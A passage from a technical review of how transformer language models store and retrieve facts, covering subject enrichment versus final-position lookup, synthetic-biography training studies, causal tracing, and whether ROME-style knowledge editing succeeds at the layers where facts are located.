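However, the word "singer" could raise the scores of all singers, making "Stevie Wonder" more likely even if the model had not combined the relation with the song. Checking whether the scores of unrelated singers rise by as much would control for this. To test whether the model uses the name, Yang and colleagues calculated how its prediction would change if the state were altered slightly to make "Stevie Wonder" more prominent. At the best layer, this brought the prediction closer to the model's answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in only 61%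 to 65% of cases.

The two studies' results are compatible. In the question about the singer's mother, the model needs the singer's identity for a further step, so finding it early is useful. In a question about a place's coordinates, the selection can happen at later positions. The studies also measured different things, and an attribute can become more prominent in the vocabulary without becoming easier for a probe to recover.

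Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, preferred the opposite word order for this reason. The state at "Mozart" can already draw on both relations in "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", but not in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where they come after the name. They report that models answer questions in the second form less accurately.

They also studied one-step questions in this order in Llama-2 7B, such as "Mozart's mother is". The right parent's lead over the wrong one began to grow only at the relation and the final position. On their account, the state at "Mozart's" supplies features linked to both Maria and Leopold, and deeper layers at those later positions use the relation to select between them.

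In two-step questions about people, the answer that forms at "mother" can interfere with the final answer. The model answered correctly in 52% of 568 cases, but in 42% it gave the first-step answer, such as "Maria" instead of "Leopold". In the failures, the state at the first relation had a stronger influence on the prediction. So models combine a relation word with a subject that came before it, but it is harder to establish whether they combine a subject with an earlier relation in the same way.

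### What comparisons of word order leave open

Geva and colleagues split their blocking results by whether the prompt opened with the subject. Information from the subject reached the final position in the same range of layers in both groups. When the subject came later, blocking the relation did more damage, and did so across more layers.

If the state at the subject already favored the requested attribute, the final position might depend less on the relation words, so blocking them might do less damage. But the relation in these prompts includes the first token, and Geva and colleagues attribute the difference to that token's usual importance. They also blocked only what the final position reads. Blocking the subject from reading the relation would be more informative.

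Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap between the relation's effects and the subject's in relation-first prompts. This may be because the subject's state has absorbed the relation and passes both on together. They suggest instead that attention depends on where words appear in the prompt. Their measurements at the final position cannot distinguish these explanations.

Liu and colleagues added noise to the relation in a tracing experiment and found only tiny effects at the subject and the words before it. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the average effect at the last subject token was 0.04 percentage points.

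Such averages could hide an effect that occurs in only a few layers. An effect of one percentage point in two of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers would average 0.04 points. Restoring a single output also leaves the noise in every other layer and position, so the method can miss information that the model builds up gradually. The small averages give reason to doubt that any single sublayer at the subject carries the relation, but the subject's state could still differ between relations.

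### Swapping subject states between relations

A direct test would repeat Niwa and colleagues' experiment with relations instead of years, but no one appears to have published one. Agarwal swapped states at the subject, but only between prompts with the same relation, and changed the relation only at the final position. The state at "France" could still support the answer "French" after "The capital of", so a preceding relation does not remove the information needed for other questions, though it might change how strongly the state supports each attribute.

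"The mother of Mozart is" and "The father of Mozart is" would make a good pair, because they have the same structure and both are completed by a person's name. While the model processes the first prompt, researchers would replace its state at "Mozart" with the state from the second. They would then measure the model's scores for "Maria", "Leopold" and other relatives, such as Mozart's wife, Constanze.

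If enrichment is relation-agnostic, the swap should make no difference, since both states contain the same attributes. If the relation shapes enrichment, the swap should make "Leopold" more likely and "Maria" less likely, and leave "Constanze" about the same. The strong form of query-dependent retrieval also predicts no change, because the state at "Mozart" would only identify Mozart. A null result would therefore not distinguish between the two main accounts, and researchers would need other tests to learn whether the state contains both parents or neither.

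A change in the scores would need controls, because the state might only carry the word "father" to the final position, where later layers would use it. To check this, researchers could average the difference between the "father" and "mother" states over other people and add it to Mozart's state, as Niwa and colleagues did with years. If the average worked as well as the real state, the state would be carrying the question in a general form. If the real state worked much better, the relation would have changed something specific to Mozart.

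The final position can also read "mother" directly, which might hide an effect of the swap. Repeating the swap with that attention blocked would show the effect of the subject's state alone.

A further control should change the opening words without changing the question. The reason is a result in *Character Information in Language Models* by Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), who trained probes to read a word's last letter from the model's state at that word. In all 16 models, the probes seemed to do better when a question about the last letter came before the word than when the word was in a sentence with no question. The average difference was 6.2 percentage points.

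A follow-up compared "The last letter of the word" with "In the word", where the question came only after the word. Asking first gave an advantage of only 2.1 points, and in only 11 of the 16 models. Changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word" raised accuracy by 4.1 points, even though this adds no question. Spelling differs from factual knowledge, and much of it is already present in a word's starting vector. But in a test about Mozart's parents, a small shift toward "Leopold" could easily be mistaken for retrieval of his father when it might come only from the change of wording.

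If a shift toward "Leopold" survived these controls, it would count against relation-agnostic enrichment. It would also count against the idea that the lookup happens only at the final position, because the question would already have influenced retrieval at the subject.

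## Does training decide where facts are attached?

Experiments on a finished model can locate its facts, but they can't show whether training had to put them there. Mathematical constructions and small models trained on invented facts are more useful for this, because researchers can control the facts, the wording and which parts of the network are trained. They show that a transformer can store facts in several arrangements and still recall them perfectly, and that the wording of its training text affects which arrangement it learns.

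### Do facts have to be stored in one particular place?

Nichani and colleagues, whose results on storage capacity came up earlier, designed an artificial recall task. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation among random filler tokens, and the model must give the matching answer at the end. Every relation has its own set of answers, so no word is an answer to both "capital" and "president".

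One of their two one-layer designs stores the facts in attention, and the other stores them in the MLP. In the attention-only design, a head that attends to "France" promotes every answer about France, including "Paris" and the name of its president. A head that attends to "capital" promotes every capital. "Paris" is the only answer both heads promote, so it scores highest. In the other design, the heads only copy the vectors for "France" and "capital" to the final position, where an MLP converts their sum into "Paris".

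Neither design uses enrichment, because the vector for "France" is random and contains nothing about Paris. The design without an MLP also has no MLP lookup at the final position, but it relies on addition, so it would fail for Jack and Alice.

Nichani and colleagues also trained small models on 1,024 facts (32 subjects with 32 relations each). More attention weights could make up for fewer MLP weights, and vice versa, as long as the model had enough attention weights to pick out the subject and relation from the filler. The researchers did not check where the trained models stored each fact.

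The MLP that Huang and colleagues constructed can handle answers that several relations share. It has three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer:

width = 3 × number of subjects × number of answers

Jack, Alice and their two cities need 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 neurons. Three people and three cities need 27, and 1,000 people and 1,000 cities need 3 million.

This design needs many weights partly because it makes all the tokens' vectors exactly perpendicular. Huang and colleagues note that Nichani and colleagues' design, which uses nearly perpendicular vectors, needs fewer. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) gives another compact design, whose storage grows with the number of lookups times the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

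These constructions show only that MLPs can look up answers from a subject and a relation. Huang and colleagues set the weights of their MLP by hand and kept them fixed while training the attention layer. A model that learns its own MLP weights might never develop neurons that do this lookup.

### What happens when training can change the subject's vector?

Nichani and colleagues prove that no design can store facts in far fewer attention and MLP weights than theirs. But they assume that the tokens' starting vectors do not depend on the facts. If training can change those vectors, the vectors can hold the facts instead.

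*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tests this by training the same one-layer model in two ways, either letting the subjects' vectors change or freezing them at their random starting values and training only the rest of the network. The data covered 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations each, for a total of up to 65,536 facts.

| Result | Vectors can change | Vectors stay random |
|---|---|---|
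| Shortest vectors tested that allowed perfect recall of 16 relations | 128 numbers | 512 numbers |
| Can a linear map read the attributes from the subject's vector? | Almost perfectly | No better than chance |
| Errors that give another attribute of the same subject | 84% | 39% |

The errors come from models with vectors too short to store all the facts, compared at about 57% accuracy. If a subject's short vector holds many attributes, we would expect the model to sometimes pick the wrong one, such as a person's workplace when the question is about their birthplace. This was by far the most common error when the vectors could change.

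So the same network can store the facts in the subjects' vectors or in its other weights, and training stored them in the vectors when it could change them. A language model is closer to this case, since training can change both its starting vectors and the early layers that process a name. But its names share tokens, so the early layers would have to add the facts about a person after combining the tokens of the full name. The experiment shows that training can favor storage at the subject, but not that early MLPs will learn to do this for names with several tokens.

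### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled how a model encounters each fact by using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work in six sentences. One begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996," and calls her "she" in the later sentences. Each sentence comes from a pool of about 50 templates.

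In the simplest version, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on one biography per person, with the attributes always in the same order. They then trained it further on questions about half the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also seen.

The model could complete the biographies almost perfectly, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger models and different ways of training on the questions did not solve the problem. The model did best on birth dates, at 33%, the only attribute that always comes right after the name.

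To find where the attributes were available, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states, while allowing small changes to the tokens' starting vectors. In one method, P-probing, they gave the model a biography and tested whether probes could read all six attributes from each of six positions, one just before each attribute. If a probe can read Anya's employer before her birth date appears, the model does not need the rest of the biography to supply it.

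The table compares four kinds of training text. The last column shows how often the probe identified the first token of the employer's name before the biography mentioned any attribute. Always guessing the most common token would be right 1.5% of the time.

| Training text for each person | Test questions answered correctly | Employer readable at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% | About 2% |
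| Five rewordings, same order | 41% | 5.5% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% | 97% |
| Five rewordings, each in random order | 96.6% | 99.9% |

When the model was trained on one biography per person, the accuracy of predicting the employer stayed at about 2% until the token just before it, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had therefore memorized the employer but needed the preceding text to produce it. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it had learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only Anya's name lacks those clues.

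Having the name near the fact also seems to matter. With the five rewordings in a fixed order, replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence raised the probe's accuracy for the employer at the start from 5.5% to 98.1%.

The other method, Q-probing, gives the model only a person's name between a start token and an end token, then reads the attributes at the end token. Its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on the test questions. Since the input contains no question, the results are good evidence that training on varied text makes many attributes available from the name alone, as enrichment predicts.

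Both methods read the last layer at a token after the name, so they do not show which layer retrieved the attributes or whether retrieval happened at the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also did not change the states to test whether the model uses them to answer. The results from single biographies do not clearly show query-dependent retrieval, because the model relied on other attributes in the text as well as on the subject and relation.

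### Why would rewording tie a fact to the name?

The low score on questions could partly come from the switch from biographies to questions. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, avoided this switch by testing two small architectures, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on new biographies of the same people. With one training biography per person, the models correctly predicted the first token of 15% and 14% of attributes in the new biographies, respectively. With five, they predicted about 95%. Accuracy on the training text was about 95% in every case, so a model can also fail when only the wording changes.

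They explain this with a mathematical analysis of a simplified one-layer model, in which training increases attention to tokens that narrow down the answer. If a phrase such as "studying until midnight" appears in only a few biographies, and several of those people studied math, the phrase is a useful clue to "math". With more biographies, the same phrase appears alongside many majors and is a weaker clue to any one of them, so attention shifts to the name. In an example biography, models trained on five versions attended more to the name. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the shift in attention caused the higher accuracy.

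*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) finds that, in its model, later training on questions makes facts easier to extract if the original text expressed them in many ways. Some facts can stay inaccessible if the rewordings and questions cover too few of the forms in which the model stored them.

### Can other people's biographies make the difference?

Not every fact needs varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and trained the model on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people, whose own training text was unchanged, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probing also showed that these people's attributes became more directly available from their names. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra text had to resemble the biographies.

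Mixing questions into the training from the start also helped. A model trained on one biography per person, along with questions about half the people, answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. How a model stores a fact therefore depends on what else it is learning, as well as on how often and in how many ways the text states that fact.

The type of training matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model to fill in hidden words, and even when the training biographies were varied, it answered well only about birth dates and majors. If the model has to fill in "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the state next to it is an easier clue than the person's name. This is another reason not to assume that knowledge neurons in BERT have counterparts in GPT-style models.

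### When does recall develop during training?

Nichani and colleagues found that a model can learn what kind of answer a question needs before it learns which answer is right. They studied a simplified attention model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation. At first, the model gives each of the 32 answers a probability of about 3%. It then learns to use the relation, and gives each of the 8 answers that fit about 12.5%. At this stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a capital, but not necessarily Paris. It learns to use the subject later, and then answers correctly.

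The researchers prove that this middle stage occurs in the simplified model when there are many more subjects than relations. Each relation then appears in many more training prompts than each subject, so the relation is easier to learn from.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found the same stages in an eight-layer transformer trained on invented biographies. They tested it on each person's facts using wordings it had not seen for that person. The model quickly learned how common each attribute was, such as how many people were born in each city. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

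During the plateau, the model attended increasingly to the person's name when it was about to predict an attribute. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training. They then trained new models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns with the saved ones throughout. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned facts without a plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because they focused more on words such as "born in" and less on the name.

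This is good evidence that attention-based recall develops before the model stores most individual facts. Zucchet and colleagues propose that attention to the name also carries the training signal back to it. When the model gets Anya's employer wrong, training can adjust what the MLPs add at "Forger" only if that position affected the prediction. If attention to the name is weak, the correction spreads over irrelevant tokens.

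However, MLPs at the final position would also need attention to bring them the name before they could learn which employer goes with it. The experiment therefore explains why facts come after attention under both accounts, but it does not show which position's MLPs store them.

The plateau may also help explain the celebrity effect. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, apparently because the model developed its attention patterns on the frequent people and then reused them for everyone else. But too much imbalance slowed learning, probably because the model memorized the frequent people's biographies too closely.

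### Do newly learned facts use both routes?

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* compares the two positions more directly, using invented facts about films and their actors. The researchers trained four existing models on 1,000 such sets of facts, each presented in five article-style texts and five question-and-answer texts. They then ran the original models but switched to the newly trained weights at chosen tokens. Unlike replacing a hidden state, this does not overwrite what the model has already computed.

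Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the final position almost fully restored recall of the new facts. Using them everywhere else instead reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Sometimes the model needed the new weights at only one of the two positions, and sometimes at both. So a model does not always retrieve facts only at the subject, even when it has seen them in several wordings.

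The balance also differed between models. With the new weights everywhere except the final position, accuracy was close to zero in Llama 3, Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 1.1, but much higher in GPT-2 XL. The wording of the training text cannot explain this difference, because all four models learned from the same kind of text. Geva and colleagues developed their account of enrichment in two models, one of which was GPT-2 XL, so their results may overstate how much other models rely on the subject's position.

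The late MLPs at the final position needed weights from training on the tested relationships, but the attention weights could come from a model trained on text of the same form without those relationships. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention first learns a reusable way to retrieve information and MLPs then store individual facts, although here some of those MLPs act at the final position.

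### Do facts differ in this way in ordinary language models?

Ordinary training text varies in how often and in how many ways it states each fact, so a model might make some facts available at the subject and retrieve others later. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) covers 11 pretrained models and 70 relations, and provides evidence that the relations do differ.

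They first trained a linear probe to read an attribute from the last subject token, such as the continent from "Paris" in "Paris is located in". They then assigned an arbitrary word to each answer, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and trained the model to match some places with their words. For example, the model learned to match Paris with "crab", but nothing in this training explained that the words stood for continents. Finally, they tested whether the model also chose "crab" for Munich.

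The models did this much better for relations that the probe could read accurately before the extra training. Within each model, the correlation between probe accuracy and this performance across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. A model can therefore recall two relations equally well even when the probe can easily read only one of them from the subject.

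The model's errors also tended to match the probe's answers. If the model wrongly chose "zebra" for Munich, for example, the word stood for Asia. These wrong answers were more often among the probe's top answers than among the original model's. This suggests that the model learned the new words by building on information readable at the subject, even when it could recall the correct fact by other means.

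Mehri and Schütze did not control how the models originally learned these facts. They measured how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, but not how many ways the text expressed each fact or how close the fact was to the subject's name. Those two features affected the results for the invented biographies, but it is unknown whether they also explain why some real relations are easier to read than others.

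## Does locating a fact tell an editor where to change it?

If a model stores the owner of Beats Music in a particular MLP, someone who wants to change that fact should presumably edit that MLP. Following this reasoning, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, then edited the weights there with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME worked well, and they took its success as further evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts about the subject. Later studies found that edits also succeed in layers where causal tracing detects little.

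### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", the runs are:

1. Clean run: the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
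3. Restored run: they keep the noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer.

A state's effect is how much restoring it raises the answer's probability. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicts correctly, the noise lowered the answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state at the last subject token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. States at the final position also had large effects in the last layers, which Meng and colleagues expected because the prediction comes from there.

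Restoring only MLP outputs or only attention outputs separated the effects of the two sublayers. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so each test restored ten neighboring layers at once. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, peaking around layer 17, compared with 1.6 points for attention. At the final position, attention mattered more. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar results, although attention in the first layers at the subject mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

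They also restored a clean state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept it. The early states therefore depend on the middle MLPs for their effect, and the higher-layer states already contain what those MLPs add.

This fits enrichment, but it doesn't show that the middle MLPs add "Seattle". The noise hides which subject the prompt is about, so restoring a clean state brings back the subject's identity along with any attributes. The middle MLPs might still be identifying the subject from the tokens of its name. A strong effect at layer 15 also doesn't mean that the fact is stored there, because the state at that layer includes everything that earlier layers added.

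### How ROME changes one fact

ROME edits the second matrix, W, of a single MLP (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). It inserts a new key k and value v into the linear memory described earlier, where Wk ≈ v.

The key is the activity of the MLP's neurons at the last subject token, averaged over several random openings. To find the value, ROME searches for a vector that, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model give the new attribute, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model treats the Space Needle as.

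The edited matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Λ is the difference between the new output and the old one, divided by a number chosen so that Ŵk = v. C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that many keys share. Among all matrices that return v for k, Ŵ disturbs the existing pairs least. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

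For any other key q, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. Suppose we can ignore C, and that Beats Music has the key (1, 0) and YouTube has the key (0, 1). The MLP outputs a score for Apple and a score for Google, and W currently returns (1, 0) for Beats Music and (0, 1) for YouTube. To make Google the owner of Beats Music, the editor sets v to (0, 1), which gives Λ = (−1, 1). YouTube's output does not change, because the dot product of its key with (1, 0) is 0. For a third subject with the key (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6, so its output shifts by (−0.6, 0.6).

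This design fits the enrichment account, because the MLP writes the new value at the subject's name and attention in later layers has to extract it. The relation is used only to search for v, with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records. The table shows how often the new, false attribute became more likely than the true one, for the edited prompt and for paraphrases. The last column shows how often the true attribute remained more likely for prompts about similar subjects.

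| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Finetuning one MLP layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 29% | 28% | 73% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

They also took the key from other tokens and edited other layers. Edits worked best when the key came from the last subject token, and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing peaked. They saw this match as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

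Edits at later tokens may also do poorly because the keys there are poorly suited to rank-one edits. An MLP uses the same weights at every position, so "editing at the last subject token" only means using the key from that token. Liu and colleagues found that keys at the final position are more alike for different subjects with the same relation than for paraphrases of one question. A rank-one edit with such a key would tend to affect other subjects and miss paraphrases, even if the model normally looks up the answer there. Comparing edits at different tokens therefore tests how well the keys suit this type of edit, as well as where the fact is.

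### Do edits work best where tracing finds the fact?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knows. Editors usually change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, editing layer 6 with ROME should work better on facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer.

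For each fact and layer, they calculated two numbers:

tracing effect = (P restored − P noisy) / (P clean − P noisy)

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

The first line uses the probability of the true attribute, with five neighboring MLP layers restored. The second uses the probability of the new attribute before and after the edit. For example, if an edit raises the new attribute's probability from 2% to 90%, the rewrite score is 0.88/0.98, or 0.90.

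At layer 6, the tracing effect and the rewrite score had a correlation of −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures make the contrast look larger than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. For paraphrases, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, which left more room for tracing to add something, but including the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%.

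Hase and colleagues still found no useful link between tracing and editing when they varied the method. They measured tracing effects only at the last subject token, set MLP outputs to zero instead of using noise, and looked separately at 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, since the new fact need not go where the old one was. Knowing the location should be more useful for erasing a fact, so the study also tested edits that lower the probability of the true attribute. For these edits, tracing explained at most an additional 0.3% of the variation in rewrite scores. Tracing explained the most, an additional 3.2%, in an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the true attribute even with noise on the subject.

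### Why can an edit succeed elsewhere?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same hidden state. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, but it undermines using tracing to decide which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues also note a problem with their explanation. Swapping layers badly damages the model, so the layer at which information enters the hidden state ought to matter.

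ROME adjusts v until the whole model gives the new answer, so v can become strong enough to override the old attribute, wherever that attribute comes from. The formula doesn't require W to have stored the old attribute.

Newer models also seem to have layers that suit editing in general. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared each fact's own best layer with the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer reached 98.7% to 100% accuracy on the edited prompts, compared with 100% for the individually chosen layers. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, as the table shows. The table also gives the accuracy when causal tracing chose the layer.

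| WikiBio | Each fact's best layer | Best single layer | Layer chosen by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89% | 83% | 69% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93% | 85% | 68% |

A layer where edits work for almost every fact is unlikely to be where the model stores all of them. It may just be a good place to add information, with enough later layers to process the new value and make it available to attention.

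Even an edit that works only at the suspected location can mislead if the edits tried elsewhere are poor. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Probes identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Shifting these heads' outputs toward values typical of truthful answers worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the 16 heads are special.

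Wang and Veitch then used finetuning to search for the best edit at each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to finetuning the whole model. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own. Truthfulness is a general tendency, so the result may not fully apply to a single fact, such as one about Beats Music. But it shows that an advantage for one location can come from the editing method.

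Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. It can activate a dormant pathway, which can change the answer but normally plays no part in producing it. They connect this to rank-one fact editing and propose it as an explanation for the mismatch between where facts are located and where edits work.

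An edit therefore needs only a path from its location to the output in order to work. Showing that the model stores the fact there also requires evidence that the unedited model gets the fact from those weights. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) gives an example of such evidence in a model built with a memory divided into separate sites. One site receives 93% to 98% of the weight when the model reads a given fact, and interventions on the wrong site leave recall intact. ROME, by contrast, can edit facts successfully at most of GPT-J's layers.

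### How much processing does the subject need?

Hochman and colleagues offer a different explanation of the mismatch, based on which layers must process the subject before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model.

They first looked for the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the states at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, which they call locking, and ran the rest of the model as usual. The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer where the subject can be locked and the model still answers "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, though some facts needed 15 layers or more.

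They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. At the skipped layers, they used states from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates. The paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the starting vectors as a step. A third of LLaMA's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

When the researchers allowed the path to end later, they found an alternative for 80% of the facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. The true number of paths could be higher, because the search tried only some combinations of layers.

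The state at the end of the path is necessary but often not enough. Replacing it and all later subject states with those for Bill Gates made the model fail in more than 99% of cases. But when the researchers kept this final state in all later layers and put Gates's states in the earlier ones, LLaMA still failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later tokens therefore seem to read the subject at several stages, not only from its final state.

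Some of these failures could come from Gates's states, which favor "English", so the researchers also put Merkel's final state in every layer, leaving none of Gates's states. LLaMA still failed in 37% of cases and Qwen in 63%. Gates's states cannot explain these failures, but the earliest layers may have been unable to use a state from a later layer.

Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds when it changes a step that the subject's state has to pass through, whether or not that step contains the fact. This would explain why a good editing layer need not have a strong tracing effect. It also fits with overriding, since a strong enough change to one step can outweigh what other layers supply. But they did not edit any weights, so they did not test whether edits work better at layers on a fact's path.

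The early end of the subject's processing is also consistent with both accounts. Four or five layers might be enough just to combine the tokens of a name. Attention and the MLPs at later positions still run after locking, so they could then turn Merkel's identity into "German".

Another test is weak evidence against the idea that the path only builds an identity. The researchers inserted states from along each path into a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and checked whether the model could write out the subject's full name. It succeeded with at least one state on only 12.9% of LLaMA's paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. These low figures do not rule out an identity code, because a state can identify someone without letting the model write out the name in another prompt.

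The study also does not show that enrichment is independent of the relation. Most of its prompts put the relation first, so "mother tongue" could already have influenced what the layers wrote at "Merkel". The researchers compared the two orders and found no strong trend, but few prompts put the subject first. They also tested only the attribute that the prompt requested, and a state that is sufficient for "German" may not contain Merkel's birthplace or occupation.

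### The same fact from two directions

An editor can also change a fact through its relation. One example in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) changes Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. An entity-side edit trains the model to answer "What is the twin city of Lyon?" with "Manila". A relation-side edit trains it to complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city". Both edits express the same fact, so one might expect either to produce both answers.

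The table gives ROME's results in GPT-2 XL. Success is the share of cases where the intended answer became more likely than the unwanted one, and the margin is the average difference between their probabilities, in percentage points.

| Edit | Success when asked for the city | Margin | Success when asked for the relation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity side | 99.9% | 97.9 | 96.1% | 0.17 |
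| Relation side | 27.9% | −3.7 | 99.99% | 86.7 |

The relation-side edit hardly affected answers to questions about the city. Its score of 27.9% is not far above the 22% that Meng and colleagues measured in the unedited GPT-2 XL.

There is little sign of real transfer in either direction. The entity-side edit had a much higher success rate, 96.1% on questions about the relation, but its margin there was only 0.17 points. Editing knowledge neurons succeeded on 83.4% of the same questions but only 30.5% of questions about the city, so a high success rate on the relation questions does not require an effective edit.

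In a follow-up, *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) conclude that models store entities and relations separately. They also repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation instead of the subject. Restoring states helped in the early layers at the relation's tokens, and restoring attention outputs helped in the middle layers at the relation's last token. From this they infer that attention layers store relational knowledge as well.

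Neither conclusion necessarily follows. The two questions name different things and have different answers, so a model could use separate computations for them even if it stored the entities and relations together. The middle attention layers might also just carry the relation to where the model needs it. The failure to transfer does show that an edit changes how the model gets from certain inputs to certain outputs without changing everything that expresses the fact. Both accounts are compatible with this, since they only describe how a model gets from a subject and relation to an attribute, not how it gets from two entities to the relation between them.

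### Where should an editor intervene?

The enrichment account implies that an editor should change an early or middle MLP, using a key from the last subject token, so that the new attribute is in place before attention reads it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that many editing methods still do this, and justifies the choice of key by its results in practice.

On the query-dependent account, an editor should change later MLPs, using a key from the final position that reflects both subject and relation. Because that key changes with the wording, the edit would have to cover several phrasings. *SCAN* (2026), an editing method that traces which components contribute to each fact, gives some reason to test this option. It finds about half of those components at the last token in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. The components cluster in shallow and middle-to-deep layers. After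 1,000 sequential edits, the method beat its competitors on almost every measure, so an editor need not assume that facts sit in one early block of MLPs.

ROME's success shows that later components can turn a change at the subject into a new answer, even for paraphrases the editor did not use. This supports the weak form of enrichment, in which the subject's state can carry useful attributes. But it does not show that the unedited model stored the old attribute in the MLP that ROME edited.

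Success on paraphrases also does not rule out query-dependent retrieval. Suppose the state at "Space Needle" only identifies the tower, and later MLPs look up its city. An edit could make that state resemble the Eiffel Tower's, and the later MLPs would then retrieve "Paris" however the question was phrased. But they might also retrieve the Eiffel Tower's height and architect when the model is asked about the Space Needle's. ROME's penalty would not reliably prevent this, because it only protects what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", and both are towers. Checking whether the Space Needle's other attributes survive the edit would therefore be a more informative test.

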